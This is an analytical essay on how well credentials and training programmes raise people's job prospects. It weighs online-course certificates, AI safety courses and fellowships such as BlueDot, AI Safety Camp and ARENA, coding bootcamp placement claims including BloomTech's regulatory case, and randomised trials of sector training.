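Rivas, Baker and Evans (2021), in *The Value of MOOC Certificates versus Traditional Credentials and Experience*, asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to choose between imaginary freelance web developers. Respondents preferred every kind of traditional qualification, including a community college certificate, to one from an open online course. They preferred a developer with an online certificate to one with no listed credential by 61 percentage points, however much experience the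 two had. That gap is weak evidence of how much the certificate is worth, because even a slight preference can decide nearly every choice between otherwise similar profiles, and the respondents were ordinary American adults who would not have to work with the developer they picked.

In a newer experiment, reported in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) showed pairs of CVs to 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States, and asked whom they would interview. Some CVs didn't mention AI skills, some claimed them without proof, and some listed a certificate from LinkedIn Learning, a university or a technology company. The skills were mostly practical, such as using AI to debug code or automate office work.

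Mentioning AI skills raised the chance of an interview by 8 to 15 percentage points, and backing the claim with a certificate added little. Among candidates with no disadvantage of age or education, those with a company certificate had a 62% chance, compared with 50% for a candidate equally matched with a rival, but the range of uncertainty overlapped heavily with that for an uncertified claim. Stephany and colleagues report that a university certificate clearly beat an uncertified claim in one group, office assistants without a bachelor's degree, but their estimates hardly support this. The university certificate multiplied the odds of an interview by about 2.8 and the uncertified claim by about 2.5, a gap well within the margin of error, and the other two certificates did worse than the uncertified claim. For older software engineers, the uncertified claim had the largest estimated effect.

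Recruiters answering a survey face no consequences for a bad choice, and may accept claims that they would check before hiring. Executives' opinions are probably even less reliable. EdSurge's *Employers Claim to Value Alternative Credentials. Do Their Practices Match Their Promises?* (2022) describes research by the Society for Human Resource Management in which executives said they backed alternative credentials, but the managers and HR staff who screen applicants did not always value them.

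For *The Value of Postsecondary Credentials in the Labor Market* (2016), Deming, Yuchtman and colleagues sent fictitious CVs to real employers and counted personal replies. According to a summary by the research network J-PAL, they sent 10,492 CVs to about 2,600 openings in five American cities between April and July 2014, four to each opening. The CVs listed conventional qualifications, including degrees taken entirely online, but no open online courses. For business jobs that required a bachelor's degree, 9.1% of CVs with a degree from an unselective public university got a reply. The rate was about 2 percentage points (22%) lower for degrees from for-profit colleges that taught mainly online.

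The online colleges in the experiment were also large, fast-growing for-profit companies, so online teaching may not be the reason they did worse. *An Experimental Study of the Value of Postsecondary Credentials* (Deming, 2017) found that for-profit colleges with a local campus did only 0.7 points worse than the public universities, but that estimate is too imprecise to separate the effect of being online from the effect of being for-profit. The replies also date from well before the pandemic, when an online degree was more unusual.

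For health jobs that didn't require a certificate, employers replied more often to applicants with one from a public college than from a for-profit college. For those that did require one, such as licensed nursing and pharmacy technician jobs, the type of college made no difference. Many of these jobs also require a licence, so employers had separate proof of competence.

### Wages and surveys of graduates

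Larger studies without random assignment mostly find small gains. *Market Value of Non Degree Credentials* (Levy Yeyati, Seyal and Henn, 2025) analysed 37.7 million American CVs. According to Brookings' summary, a worker's first credential relevant to the job was associated with 3.8% higher wages, and a first irrelevant one with 1.8% higher wages. Workers without a college education gained 1.5 to 2 times as much as graduates.

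For simple certificates and badges, the gain did not depend on relevance, which the researchers interpret as evidence of signalling. It could just as well be a selection effect, since people who take irrelevant courses in the evenings may be the sort who get promoted anyway, even if no employer notices the certificate. A later analysis of more than 156 million CVs, which Brookings (2026) describes, concluded that many of these credentials bring little or no return.

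Surveys of graduates are weaker still. InvestmentNews' *Want to find a new job or start a business?* reported a 2015 survey, run partly by Coursera's own staff, in which 9% of respondents said an open course had helped them start a business. Respondents had to judge for themselves what would have happened without the course, and people it hadn't helped had less reason to reply. Simply Statistics' *The economic consequences of MOOCs* (2018) instead studied the link between completing a Johns Hopkins team's own data science courses and students' later economic fortunes. But people who finish a course differ from those who give up, as the trial in Colombia illustrates.

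### From open courses to a small research field

The finding about completion applies best to self-study. If thousands of people start a free alignment syllabus, nearly all of them will probably quit before the end, and a weekly email won't change that. The finding applies much less to cohort courses such as BlueDot's, which have admissions and scheduled discussions. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente cite research on ordinary colleges that found advisers, tutors and peer groups were the most important supports for students. The phone calls in Costa Rica don't contradict this, because nobody there was expecting the learner to attend.

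The experiments give some support to the idea that a certificate matters most for people with nothing else to show. But most of them concern general job markets, where a recruiter may have only a page of text about an applicant. A certificate probably matters less to a laboratory that reads applicants' code and sets its own tests, just as a pharmacy that requires a licence doesn't care which college the applicant attended.

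An open course also admits everyone and provides no mentor. An employer can't infer from its certificate that experienced researchers chose this person from twenty applicants, and no teacher from the course can describe how the person works. Fellowships offer both selection and mentorship, so the small effects of open courses are weak evidence against them. Those effects are stronger evidence that listing an unselective course on a CV won't help much.

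An alignment programme could copy Athey and Palikot's design by, for example, randomly choosing which graduates to recommend to employers or whose profiles to help improve. But by a standard rule of thumb, detecting a gain of 1 percentage point on a base of 17% takes about 45,000 people, several times BlueDot's total number of alumni. A programme with 500 graduates could reliably detect only gains of about 9 or 10 points or more. It could find out whether a personal recommendation makes a big difference, but would have far too few graduates to measure the effect of a line on LinkedIn.

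## Do part-time AI safety courses bring new people into the field?

Two part-time programmes have tried to measure their effect without an experiment, by looking up past participants and judging whether each would have ended up in AI safety anyway. BlueDot Impact did this for its own 2022 alignment course, and AI Safety Camp paid an outside firm to do it. The results suggest that each programme brought between 5% and 10% of its participants into the field, but both figures depend heavily on how the evaluators decided whom to count.

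### BlueDot's 2022 course

The founders of BlueDot Impact received 450 applications for the course and made 342 offers (76%). The application form asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety, and career plans. From the answers, BlueDot judged that 18 of the 342 people offered places (5%) were already working on AI safety.

Two years later, BlueDot's staff looked up all 342 online, checking LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety. They also sent alumni a survey in January 2024, though BlueDot doesn't report how many people answered it. They concluded that 123 people were working roughly full-time on AI safety. BlueDot gives this as 37%, but 123 of 342 is 36%.

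Before the course began, 85 of the 105 additional people had said on their application forms that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, either because they had a different one in mind or because they had no career plans. BlueDot compared these 20 people's original plans with what they had done since, read their survey answers, and judged that most would not be in the field without the course, but in the conclusion of the same analysis it credits the course with all 20.

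If all 20 count, and each student cost about £440, the sums are:

share of those admitted = 20 ÷ 342 = 5.8%

cost per added person = 342 × £440 ÷ 20 = £7,524

If "most of the 20" means 12, the share falls to 3.5% and the cost per added person rises to about £12,500. The cost per student has also changed since, to £1,200 in 2023 and an expected £550 in 2024, according to BlueDot's *Case for support 2024–2026*. At the 2022 success rate, those costs would mean about £20,500 and £9,400 per added person, but BlueDot has not published a comparable success rate for either year.

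The figure of 20 could be too high. OpenAI released ChatGPT ten months after the course began, and Bernardi (2024), who co-founded BlueDot and helped run the 2022 course, recalls in *How educational courses help build fields* how much the landscape changed once human-level AI was regularly in the news. Someone who had no career plans in January 2022, but was curious enough to apply for a course on alignment, might have turned to AI safety a year later because of the news. Under its method, BlueDot would still credit the course.

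It could also be too low, because people often fail to act on tentative plans, and some of the 85 might have given up without the course. It would help to know how many of the 219 people who were not in the field by 2024 once had similar plans, but BlueDot doesn't report this.

BlueDot says the course helped the 85 find suitable jobs sooner, but doesn't estimate how much sooner. This benefit could be as large as that of bringing in newcomers. If the course helped each of the 85 start six months earlier, it added about 42 years of work, slightly more than the 20 newcomers would do in two years. The six-month figure is only illustrative, since nobody measured it.

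### Who counts as a graduate?

BlueDot calls the 123 people "graduates", but in 2022 it didn't track who attended the sessions or did the reading. The 342 are people who received an offer. Some of them may have dropped out in the first week or never turned up, and then entered the field by another route.

In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) reports that 67% of participants in that BlueDot course attended the eighth session and 50% submitted a project. These rates are far better than the completion rates of open online courses. But if attendance was similar in 2022, more than 100 of the 342 people left before the end.

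Jones also reports that participants learned about the field very well. BlueDot was less satisfied with their skills and motivation, and thought that most participants' research taste had improved from "poor" to "okay". The claim that the course brought in 20 new people depends on the course having changed their motivation, and two years later BlueDot's staff thought this was one of the things they did less well. But the course had changed a good deal in between, and the earlier course could have brought in 20 of its 342 participants without changing most participants' motivation.

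The 123 may not all be alignment researchers either, since work in policy or operations could count. About a month later, the organisation used the result to raise money and described the same people as working in "impactful AI safety roles", but it had tested only whether they worked in the field, not how much their work achieved.

### The newer claim of 25%

BlueDot Impact's current home page states that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) points out that BlueDot doesn't define such roles or give a denominator or method.

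Each omission could change the meaning of the 25% figure a lot. If "graduate" means someone who submitted a project, and half of participants do, 25% of graduates is only 12.5% of participants. An impactful role could be a permanent research job, an internship or a place on a fellowship. BlueDot now also teaches biosecurity and gives people grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to change careers, so a graduate living on one of those grants might count too. Some people may also have had the job, or an offer, before they started the course. The 2022 analysis did report how many people were already in the field.

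The claim seems to cover either a smaller group of people or a wider set of jobs than a reader might assume. BlueDot has more than 10,000 alumni, and a quarter of them would be at least 2,500 people. But BlueDot also writes on the same page that only a few thousand people in the world are working to make AI go well, so its graduates would make up a large share of the field. That is possible, but if BlueDot could show it, it would presumably publish a list of those graduates.

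The two figures also don't show whether the courses have improved. The 36% is of everyone admitted, measured about two years later, and includes people who were already in the field when they began. The 25% is of people who finished, measured after six months.

### How Arb Research traced the camp's alumni

AI Safety Camp participants work in teams on research projects, so an evaluator can look for later research as well as jobs. Arb Research, a consultancy the camp hired, examined the publication records of 101 people from the camp's fourth, fifth and sixth rounds. All three rounds took place online, and enough time had passed for participants to publish.

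Sam Holton, who led the work, looked for people who had published nothing before the camp and at least one thing afterwards. The test was fairly strict because it excluded papers from the camp project or from work that continued it. Of the 101 people, 21 (21%) passed. Another 27 had published in AI or AI safety, but either they had published before the camp or all their published work came from it.

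On an optimistic estimate, none of the 21 would have published in the field without the camp. For a more cautious estimate, Arb removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related subject. That left eight people (7.9%) whose careers the camp had plausibly diverted towards AI safety. Fabien Roger, then at the research organisation Redwood Research, was a representative example.

Arb's method, like BlueDot's, can undercount or overcount the people brought into the field. Its cautious estimate leaves out machine learning researchers who switched to alignment because of the camp, and people who became engineers at safety organisations but published nothing. It may also include newcomers without research experience who were already determined to enter the field. A single publication is a lower bar than regular research, and the first count included papers on AI in general.

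Arb's second source was a survey of alumni from all rounds, which 24 of about 249 people answered. Four of them (17%) called the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment work. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. People with very good or very bad experiences are the most likely to answer such a survey, so 17% is probably too high. If the camp was pivotal for none of the roughly 225 people who didn't answer, the share would be 4 of 249, or 1.6%.

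That assumption is too harsh to give a realistic estimate, but it shows how little a survey with a 10% response rate can establish. The four answers are also weak evidence. Arb gives the number as five elsewhere, and one of the people who called the camp pivotal was Gavin Leech, a co-founder of Arb.

Holton thought the 7.9% figure was the most reasonable and gave a 70% probability that between 5% and 10% of participants would become new researchers if the camp continued in the same form. With only eight cases, chance alone gives a 95% range of about 4% to 15%, which doesn't account for the possibility that Arb misjudged some of the eight.

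### From $6,000 to $60,000 per researcher

To estimate the cost of each new researcher, Arb assumed that the camp would have 100 participants a year. The organisers had proposed a budget of between $60,000 and $300,000. The cost is the budget divided by the number of new researchers:

| Yearly budget | If 10% become researchers | If 5% become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
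| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

Arb used the two middle values, $12,000 and $30,000, as its main range. The budget affects the cost more than the conversion rate does, since the budget varies by a factor of five and the conversion rate by a factor of two. If the conversion rate is 1.6%, the harsh survey figure, the cost would be about $37,000 to $187,000.

Much of the larger budget would go to participants. In a later fundraising appeal, AI Safety Camp said $70,000 would pay for 35 projects and $300,000 for 40, with the extra $230,000 covering stipends. The highest estimate is therefore close to the cost per researcher of a camp that pays the participants who need it, assuming stipends don't raise the share who become researchers. In its 2026 appeal, AI Safety Camp put the basic cost of its next round at up to $126,000. With 100 participants and Arb's conversion rates, that is $12,600 to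 $25,200 per researcher.

None of these sums includes the participants' time, which could easily be worth more than the camp's whole budget. A hundred people who each spend ten hours a week for three months put in about 13,000 hours. That is 1,300 to 2,600 hours for each new researcher, or roughly a year of full-time work. The time isn't wasted, since participants learn from it and produce some research.

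Arb compared the camp with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports AI safety work. The fund's skill-building grants averaged about $53,000 a year. The camp looks cheaper even if every such grant produced a new researcher, but Arb warns that the camp usually reaches people at an earlier stage. Many will need more training before anyone hires them.

One alumnus who commented on Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* started with the camp while taking BlueDot's course, then went on to MATS. Of the three programs, the camp probably spent the least on this person, so dividing its budget by its number of successes understates what it costs to produce a researcher.

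### Do the two results support each other?

| | BlueDot's 2022 course | AI Safety Camp, rounds 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| People traced | 342 | 101 |
| Later outcome | 123 (36%) working full-time in AI safety | 21 (21%) with a first publication |
| Judged to be new to the field because of the programme | 20 (5.8%) | 8 (7.9%) |
| Main reason for counting them | No interest in the career beforehand | No research experience beforehand |
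| Who judged | BlueDot's staff | A firm the camp hired |

Two different methods gave similar shares, which is mildly encouraging. The programmes are also similar in how selective they are, which is important for the comparison. In the discussion of Arb's assessment, one of Arb's directors recalled that the camp had admitted about 80% of applicants in 2018, while MATS admitted about 3% in 2023, and suggested that BlueDot's course was a fairer comparison for the camp than MATS.

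But each evaluator could have defended very different answers. BlueDot's data allow anything from 3.5%, if the course brought in only 12 of the 20, to 31%, if it brought in all 105. Arb's allow anything from 1.6% to 21%. Only the estimates that the evaluators thought most reasonable agree, and the two evaluators counted people who had achieved different things.

Both shares could also be too high for the same reason, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the error. Bernardi argues that people take a course because the subject already interests them, so its organisers can never know which later steps the course caused. Arb similarly warns that participants who seem to have changed direction may not have needed the camp to do so.

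Bernardi's "never" is a little too pessimistic, because BlueDot could have looked up the 108 people it rejected in 2022 the same way it looked up the people it admitted. But with only 108 people, it could have reliably detected only a difference of about 15 percentage points or more, and it claims a difference of 6. The rejected applicants were presumably also weaker or less committed to begin with.

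Arb had conflicts of interest as well. Two of its directors had attended the camp and had friends in its community, and they and the camp's organisers commented on the assessment before Arb published it. Holton worked independently and had no connection to the camp. Still, one of the organisers accepted in the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that readers should take the assessment "with a grain of salt".

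The evidence for a real effect comes mostly from individual accounts. Holton expected almost all participants to be heading into AI safety already, and was surprised to find several clear examples of people who had changed course. In the same fundraising discussion, an alumnus whose camp project had grown into research at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, said there was a good chance they would never have entered the field without the camp. People can be wrong about what they would otherwise have done, but this account is harder to dismiss than a survey response because it describes a specific project that continued.

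If the camp brings people in, its name on a CV is probably not the main reason. Of 20 survey respondents, 14 had listed the camp on later applications, but only two thought it had been crucial to getting grants or jobs. Contacts may matter more, since the typical respondent had since been in touch with five other people from the camp. The Arb director thought the main personal benefit had been encouragement and less uncertainty, and guessed that about a quarter of the cohort had needed it. Encouragement could explain how a part-time programme changes someone's career without making them a much better researcher.

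### Eighty people out of how many?

Kairos, which runs SPAR and supports university groups, reported when it announced a $50 million grant in 2026 that about 80 people had moved into full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after taking part in its programmes. An AI agent searched for past participants who now worked in the field, and staff then checked each one.

Checking by hand removes people the agent wrongly included, but it doesn't add those the agent missed, so Kairos is probably right to call the number conservative. The number is good evidence that at least 80 or so alumni of Kairos's programmes now work at organisations it considers important to AI safety, including policy organisations. But Kairos has not published the list.

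The share of participants who got such jobs is much harder to work out. Kairos wrote in a job advertisement, about a year after its founding, that it had trained more than 600 people. Eighty out of 600 would be 13%, but Kairos has run larger rounds since, and if the right total were 1,600, the share would be 5%. SPAR was also already on its fifth round when Kairos took it over in 2024, and it's unclear whether the count includes people from the first four. Adding recent participants to the total would make the programmes look worse than they are, because those people have had little time to find a job.

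The same problem affects the camp's own record of 43 jobs and ten new organisations. The camp had at least 249 alumni, so at most about 17% of them are known to have taken one of these jobs. The organisers include a job at OpenAI in the count, though they consider jobs there harmful on balance. A total like this can show a funder that a programme reaches people who go on to work in the field. But it will rise every year while the programme runs, even if each new round does worse than the last.

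Kairos believes it was mainly responsible for a large fraction of its 80 placements. It cites surveys from before and after its programmes, and notes that many of the people placed had attended no other organisation's AI safety programme, which makes it less likely that MATS or BlueDot deserves the credit. But without SPAR, some of them might have applied to AI Safety Camp instead.

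## What happened to graduates of coding bootcamps?

Coding bootcamps teach programming in a few months, and most charge thousands of dollars. They have long advertised placement rates to attract students, and regulators have checked some of those rates against the schools' own records. Researchers have also run randomised trials of a bootcamp and of similar job training, but no alignment programme has yet had such a trial.

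### How 45 jobs become 100%

Suppose 100 people enrol in a bootcamp, 80 graduate, 60 of the graduates look for work as programmers, and 45 find it. The school can divide the 45 by any of three totals:

- 45 ÷ 60 = 75% of job seekers
- 45 ÷ 80 = 56% of graduates
- 45 ÷ 100 = 45% of everyone who enrolled

All three rates are accurate. The 45% is usually the most useful to someone deciding whether to enrol, because they don't yet know whether they will graduate. It slightly understates the school's success if some of the other graduates never wanted a programming job.

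A school can raise its job placement rate without any more graduates finding jobs, by deciding afterwards whom to count. If 45 of 60 job seekers find jobs, the rate is 75%. If ten of the other 15 stop answering emails and the school drops them from the total, the rate rises to 45 ÷ 50, or 90%. If the remaining five give up and the school reclassifies them as not looking, the rate reaches 100%.

A bootcamp can also raise its reported employment rate by defining a job broadly. Flatiron School, a New York bootcamp, advertised that 98.5% of its graduates found employment. According to EdSurge's *Who's Holding Coding Bootcamp Accountability Accountable?* (2017), the state's Attorney General charged that this figure included contract and freelance work as well as full-time positions. Flatiron settled for $375,000. The Attorney General's announcement, *A.G. Schneiderman Announces $375,000 Settlement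 With Flatiron Computer Coding School* (2017), adds that the school had operated without a licence and improperly marketed its graduates' starting salaries.

### A common standard and its limits

Several bootcamps, reviewers and funders formed the Council on Integrity in Results Reporting (CIRR) to agree on one way of counting student outcomes. Its first results covered students from the first half of 2016. On average, 92% graduated, 80% found work in the field, and the starting salary was $70,412, according to Campus Technology's *92 Percent of Coding Bootcamp Students Graduate On Time* (2017). A company that lent money to bootcamp students led the effort. It had reason to want accurate figures, since unemployed graduates struggle to repay loans, but it also benefited if more people enrolled.

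The rules in CIRR's *Standards and Implementation* (2024) prevent most of the tricks above. In the first days of a course, a member school asks every student whether they intend to look for a new job in the field. It sends the answers and a list of everyone enrolled to an outside auditor. The school may exclude people who planned from the start to stay with their employer, continue studying or learn for its own sake, and people without permission to work. It can't exclude anyone who changes their mind later. Graduates who never reply stay in the total too, so the school in the example would have to report 75%.

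Codesmith, an American bootcamp, used these rules to report on the 732 people who graduated from its full-time online course in 2022. It calculated its percentages from only those graduates who had intended to look for work.

| Outcome | After 90 days | After 180 days | After 360 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any work in the field | 37.8% | 70.1% | 81.0% |
| Full-time job of six months or more | 35.7% | 66.1% | 77.4% |
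| Still looking | 56.0% | 23.4% | 12.2% |
| Could not contact | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

About 95% of Codesmith's students graduated, and about 97% of the graduates intended to look for work. The 81.0% is therefore roughly 74% of everyone who enrolled, which is still a strong result. Few of these people were freelancers or on short contracts.

CIRR used to report jobs found within 180 days of graduation, but it began moving to a full year with the 2022–23 reports. In the table, the extra six months add 11 percentage points to Codesmith's rate. The longer period makes sense when job searches take longer, but readers can't compare a school's new rate with its old one.

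Other rules are fairly generous to schools. The count of enrolled students leaves out people who quit before the deadline for a full refund. A graduate with 150 hours of paid freelance work, about four weeks at full-time hours, counts as employed in the field. So does one who declares they are starting a company full-time. If a graduate doesn't reply, the school can use a screenshot of their LinkedIn profile as evidence of a job.

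The placement rate for Codesmith's next class seems to depend a good deal on LinkedIn. Codesmith's *Against the Odds* (2025) reports that 70.1% of its full-time 2023 graduates found work in the field within a year, but only 55.8% told the school their role and salary directly. Even if everyone who reported had a job, about 14 of the 70 percentage points would have to come from LinkedIn profiles. A profile usually shows an employer and a job title, but seldom whether the job is part-time or how long it will last.

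CIRR membership is voluntary, and Codesmith acknowledges that fewer programmes now report to it. Codesmith blames the demanding rules, but schools with poor results also have a reason to leave. If they did, the remaining members would look better than the industry as a whole.

CIRR promises that its members report "100% of student outcomes", but even audited outcomes don't show what those students would have done without the course. Of the 2022 Codesmith graduates who found jobs, 8.7% became senior software engineers. A 100-day course can hardly turn a beginner into a senior engineer, so some of these graduates probably already had years of relevant experience. Their jobs count towards the placement rate as much as beginners' jobs do.

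An alignment programme could adopt CIRR's rules with little effort, but it would need to ask participants on the first day about any jobs or offers they already have. Under CIRR's current rules, ARENA could have counted as job placements the six members of its May 2026 cohort who had accepted jobs in AI safety before the bootcamp began, as long as they hadn't started those jobs yet.

### BloomTech's two sets of figures

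Lambda School, founded in 2017 and renamed BloomTech in 2022, taught web development and data science in courses of six to nine months. Tuition was mostly between $20,000 and $30,000. Most students paid through an income-share agreement, a loan repaid from their future earnings. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, published its findings on the school in its *Consent Order* (2024).

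From 2017 to 2019, the school and its chief executive, Austen Allred, claimed that 86% of students found jobs within six months. From 2019 it advertised rates of at least 71%. Over the same years it gave investors figures closer to 50%, using methods the CFPB considered more accurate. For 2020 graduates, the rate in the first half of 2021 was about 30%. Allred also tweeted that one cohort had reached 100%, but later acknowledged in a private message that the sample was one student.

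Under the usual agreement, a graduate earning more than $50,000 in a related job paid 17% of their pre-tax income each month. The graduate stopped paying after 24 payments or $30,000, whichever came first. Anyone who missed one payment went into default and owed the rest of the $30,000 at once. The school told students that the agreement was not a loan and carried no risk.

It also told students, "We don't get paid until you do." In fact it sold many of the agreements to investors soon after students signed them, typically for $7,000 to $10,000 each, and earned far more from these sales than from graduates' repayments. Internally, it recognised that it could profit by enrolling more students each month while placing fewer than half of them in qualifying jobs.

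The sale price is a rough check on the advertised rate. Graduates who finished paying had paid about $24,000 on average. If 86% of students had paid that much, each agreement would have brought in more than $20,000. Investors paid about what they would have received if 29% to 42% of students had repaid in full. They would also have wanted a profit and allowed for delays, so the true placement rate can't be calculated from the price. But the price fits the internal figures much better than the advertised ones.

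The CFPB permanently banned BloomTech from consumer lending and banned Allred from student lending for ten years. It also cancelled some of the loans the school still owned and removed the finance charge from others. BloomTech paid a penalty of $64,235 and Allred paid $100,000, reduced from $5 million each because they documented that they couldn't pay the full amount. Neither admitted nor denied the findings, and no court has tested them.

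BloomTech's 50% and Codesmith's 81% are a poor basis for comparing the schools' teaching, because BloomTech recruited people with no coding experience, including restaurant and shop workers. Nearly half of its students in 2020 had no degree or professional accreditation, whereas the typical bootcamp student has at least a bachelor's degree.

### What random assignment found

To measure what a bootcamp adds, researchers need people who wanted a place and missed it by chance. Aramburu, Goicoechea and Mobarak (2021), in *Coding Bootcamps for Female Digital Employment*, studied an intensive part-time bootcamp for women in Buenos Aires and Bogotá that had more applicants than places. They offered a random subset of applicants a place and a scholarship for most of the tuition. According to an earlier registration of the trial, Aramburu's *The Role of Skills and Peers in Closing the Gender Gap*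 (2020), the scholarship covered 60% to 80% of the cost. The design also included a second random draw to select women who would be encouraged to team up with a female classmate.

The researchers followed up shortly after the course ended and found that the programme had improved the women's coding skills. Offers were made at random, so the improvement can't be explained by the programme selecting better applicants. This is good evidence that a bootcamp can teach people to program, rather than merely certify those who already can.

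The trial is less informative about careers because the follow-up came so early. More than half of the Codesmith graduates who had found work in the field within 360 days had not found it within 90. A survey that early can miss a large benefit or detect an advantage that later disappears.

American researchers have followed people for longer in trials of sector training, which prepares low-wage workers for jobs in a particular industry. Providers screen applicants, teach those they accept the skills of an occupation and soft skills such as how to behave at work, and help with practical problems that might stop them finishing. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the randomised trials and found that these programmes raised earnings by 12% to 34% after training. For someone who would otherwise earn $20,000 a year, that is an extra $2,400 to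 $6,800.

They looked most closely at WorkAdvance, a trial with four training providers in New York City, Tulsa and northeast Ohio. *Costs, Benefits, and Five-Year Impacts from the Workadvance Evaluation* (Schaberg and Greenberg, 2019) reports that the trial enrolled 2,564 people between June 2011 and June 2013 and randomly assigned them to the programme or a comparison group. Only one provider, Per Scholas, trained people for IT jobs. The others prepared them for work in fields such as health care, manufacturing and environmental clean-up, according to MDRC, the research organisation that evaluated the programme.

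Katz and colleagues found that participants earned more because they moved into better-paid jobs in better-paying industries and occupations. A placement rate may not show this gain. Suppose 70% of the trained group and 70% of the comparison group find work, but the first group earns $18 an hour and the second $14. The programme has raised the pay of those in work by 29% without changing the employment rate.

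Schaberg and Greenberg report that sector training could still have an effect after three years, and that in some cases the effect had grown since the second year. If the programmes had only signalled ability to employers, the benefit should have faded as employers got to know their workers. New skills, or a first job that led to better jobs, would better explain lasting gains.

### Which features made the difference?

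Screening applicants, training them for particular jobs, and working closely with employers probably all help explain these results. The trials tested all three together, so they can't show how much each contributed.

In WorkAdvance, both groups had passed the screening before the random draw, so the earnings gains can't come simply from having picked better people. Screening can still make a programme more effective, because it reserves places for people who are able to finish and want the job, and it gives employers a reason to trust the people the programme sends.

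Training for a particular job lets a provider teach what employers currently want, but it also makes the programme more vulnerable if demand for that job falls.

The designers of WorkAdvance believed that staff needed deep knowledge of a sector, and relationships with its employers, to guide people into jobs and later promotions (Hendra, Schaberg and colleagues, 2016, *Two-Year Impacts of a Sectorial Training Program for Low-Income Individuals*). They based this judgement on earlier evidence. Testing the value of employer links properly would require running the same course with and without them.

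Random assignment doesn't solve the problem of displacement either. A trial counts a trained person's whole pay rise as a gain, even if someone equally good missed out on the job. Displacement is a particular concern here because the programmes worked by getting people into better jobs.

### Bootcamps and junior programming jobs in 2026

Several well-known bootcamps have closed or stopped taking students. Momentum Learning in North Carolina placed 400 graduates at 120 companies over six years before closing in 2024, and gave the rise of AI as one reason for the closure, according to Axios' *Triangle coding bootcamp closes, citing AI* (2024). Turing School, which had reported its results through CIRR, paused new enrolments in April 2025, according to its *Outcomes* page. In Nashville Software School's *Community Impact Report 2024*, the founder of another bootcamp described that year's market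 for junior technical workers as part of the most difficult market in over 20 years.

IronCircle, which taught cybersecurity online, went into liquidation in June 2026. More than 20 universities had let it use their names, and some had earned millions of dollars from this. IronCircle regularly charged as much as $18,900. For *A university-branded boot camp promised tech jobs. It delivered only debt*, Butrymowicz (2026) interviewed more than 35 former students and employees and reviewed university records. Many students said the company had given them improbable or false information about their job prospects. One of them, Christopher Collins, had trusted the course because it came through the University of Central Florida, although the university did not run it.

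The jobs that bootcamps train people for have also become scarcer. Hollingsworth and Forster (2026), in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*, put unemployment among recent computer science and computer engineering graduates at about 7.1%. They also cite a Stanford estimate that employment among workers in their early twenties in occupations exposed to AI, such as software development, is 19% lower than if it had followed the trend in less exposed fields.

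AI is only part of the explanation. Software job postings on Indeed peaked in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and the number of recent graduates in these subjects had tripled in a decade to about 362,000 in 2024. But companies now use AI for more of their programming and want people who can supervise the tools and spot bad output. The head of the Computing Research Association told Hollingsworth and Forster that experienced workers are more likely to have these skills. Bootcamp graduates therefore compete with far more degree holders for fewer junior jobs.

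Codesmith's 2022 graduates reached 70.1% employment in the field after 180 days, while its 2023 graduates took a full year to reach the same rate. The median salary after a year fell from $120,000 to $110,000. The teaching and the students may have changed a little, but the job market is the most likely reason. A school's placement rate can fall in a weak job market or rise in a boom without any change in the quality of its teaching.

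One response looks much like sector training. Professors at Georgia Tech researched what the telecoms company AT&T wanted from its interns, then trained students for a month before their internships. The college plans to expand the scheme under the name "Bootcamp to Industry".

### What alignment programmes share with sector training

Alignment fellowships screen their applicants, but they choose from a very different group than sector programmes, which take low-wage workers whose alternative is often another low-wage job. A fellowship that admits one applicant in 18 is likely to pick people who already have good prospects. An applicant with a 60% chance of getting a research job on her own can gain at most 40 percentage points. One with a 10% chance could gain up to 90, but is also less likely to get in. Competitive selection can therefore raise a fellowship's placement rate while leaving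 it less room to help the people it admits.

Alignment programmes are less like sector training in how well they prepare people for particular jobs. A programme can teach the engineering skills listed in a laboratory's job advertisement, and bootcamps such as ARENA come closest to doing so. Research taste is much harder to teach through a syllabus. The engineering skills could also become outdated quickly if AI changes research jobs the way it is changing junior programming.

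Links with employers are probably the closest match, at least for fellowships. Anthropic's staff mentor fellows whom Anthropic may later hire, a closer connection than a training provider normally has with a local employer. Online courses have much weaker links. BlueDot's participants spend most of their time with each other and a facilitator. An eight-day ML4Good camp also gives an employer little chance to see anyone's work.

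Most alignment programmes also avoid the worst feature of the bootcamp market, student debt, because they charge nothing, and fellowships pay their participants. Someone who finds no job afterwards has lost time and perhaps a salary, but doesn't owe $30,000. The programmes still depend on donors, who find it about as hard to judge the teaching as BloomTech's students did. A high placement rate helps with fundraising, so programmes have some of the same reasons as bootcamps to choose a denominator that raises it.

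## How much do intensive AI safety bootcamps teach?

ARENA's participants report learning a great deal in five weeks, and they are probably right. But ARENA measures their learning by asking them, and its published surveys end on the last day of the course. In *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students*, Feldon, Jeong and colleagues (2017) had experts grade doctoral students' work over two years and found no sign that similar short courses had helped.

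### What ARENA teaches

ARENA 8.0, the bootcamp's eighth round, ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026 and covered one subject a week:

1. Neural network basics and PyTorch, a software library for building networks. This week was optional, but all except two people came.
2. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts.
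3. Reinforcement learning, including ways of training a language model on people's preferences.
4. Evaluations, which test what a model can do or is inclined to do, and AI control, the study of how to use a model safely when it may be untrustworthy.
5. A project of the participants' own, alongside careers talks.

ARENA chose its participants with a coding test and interviews. Nearly half of the 26 who finished held or were pursuing doctorates. The cohort's backgrounds included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics, and only four people had worked as software engineers for more than a year. Nearly all could already program or do research, so their progress is a poor guide to a beginner's.

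### Self-rated gains

ARENA asked all 26 participants to rate their skills out of 10 just before the course and again on the last day. It had done the same with the 29 people in ARENA 7.0, which ran in January and February.

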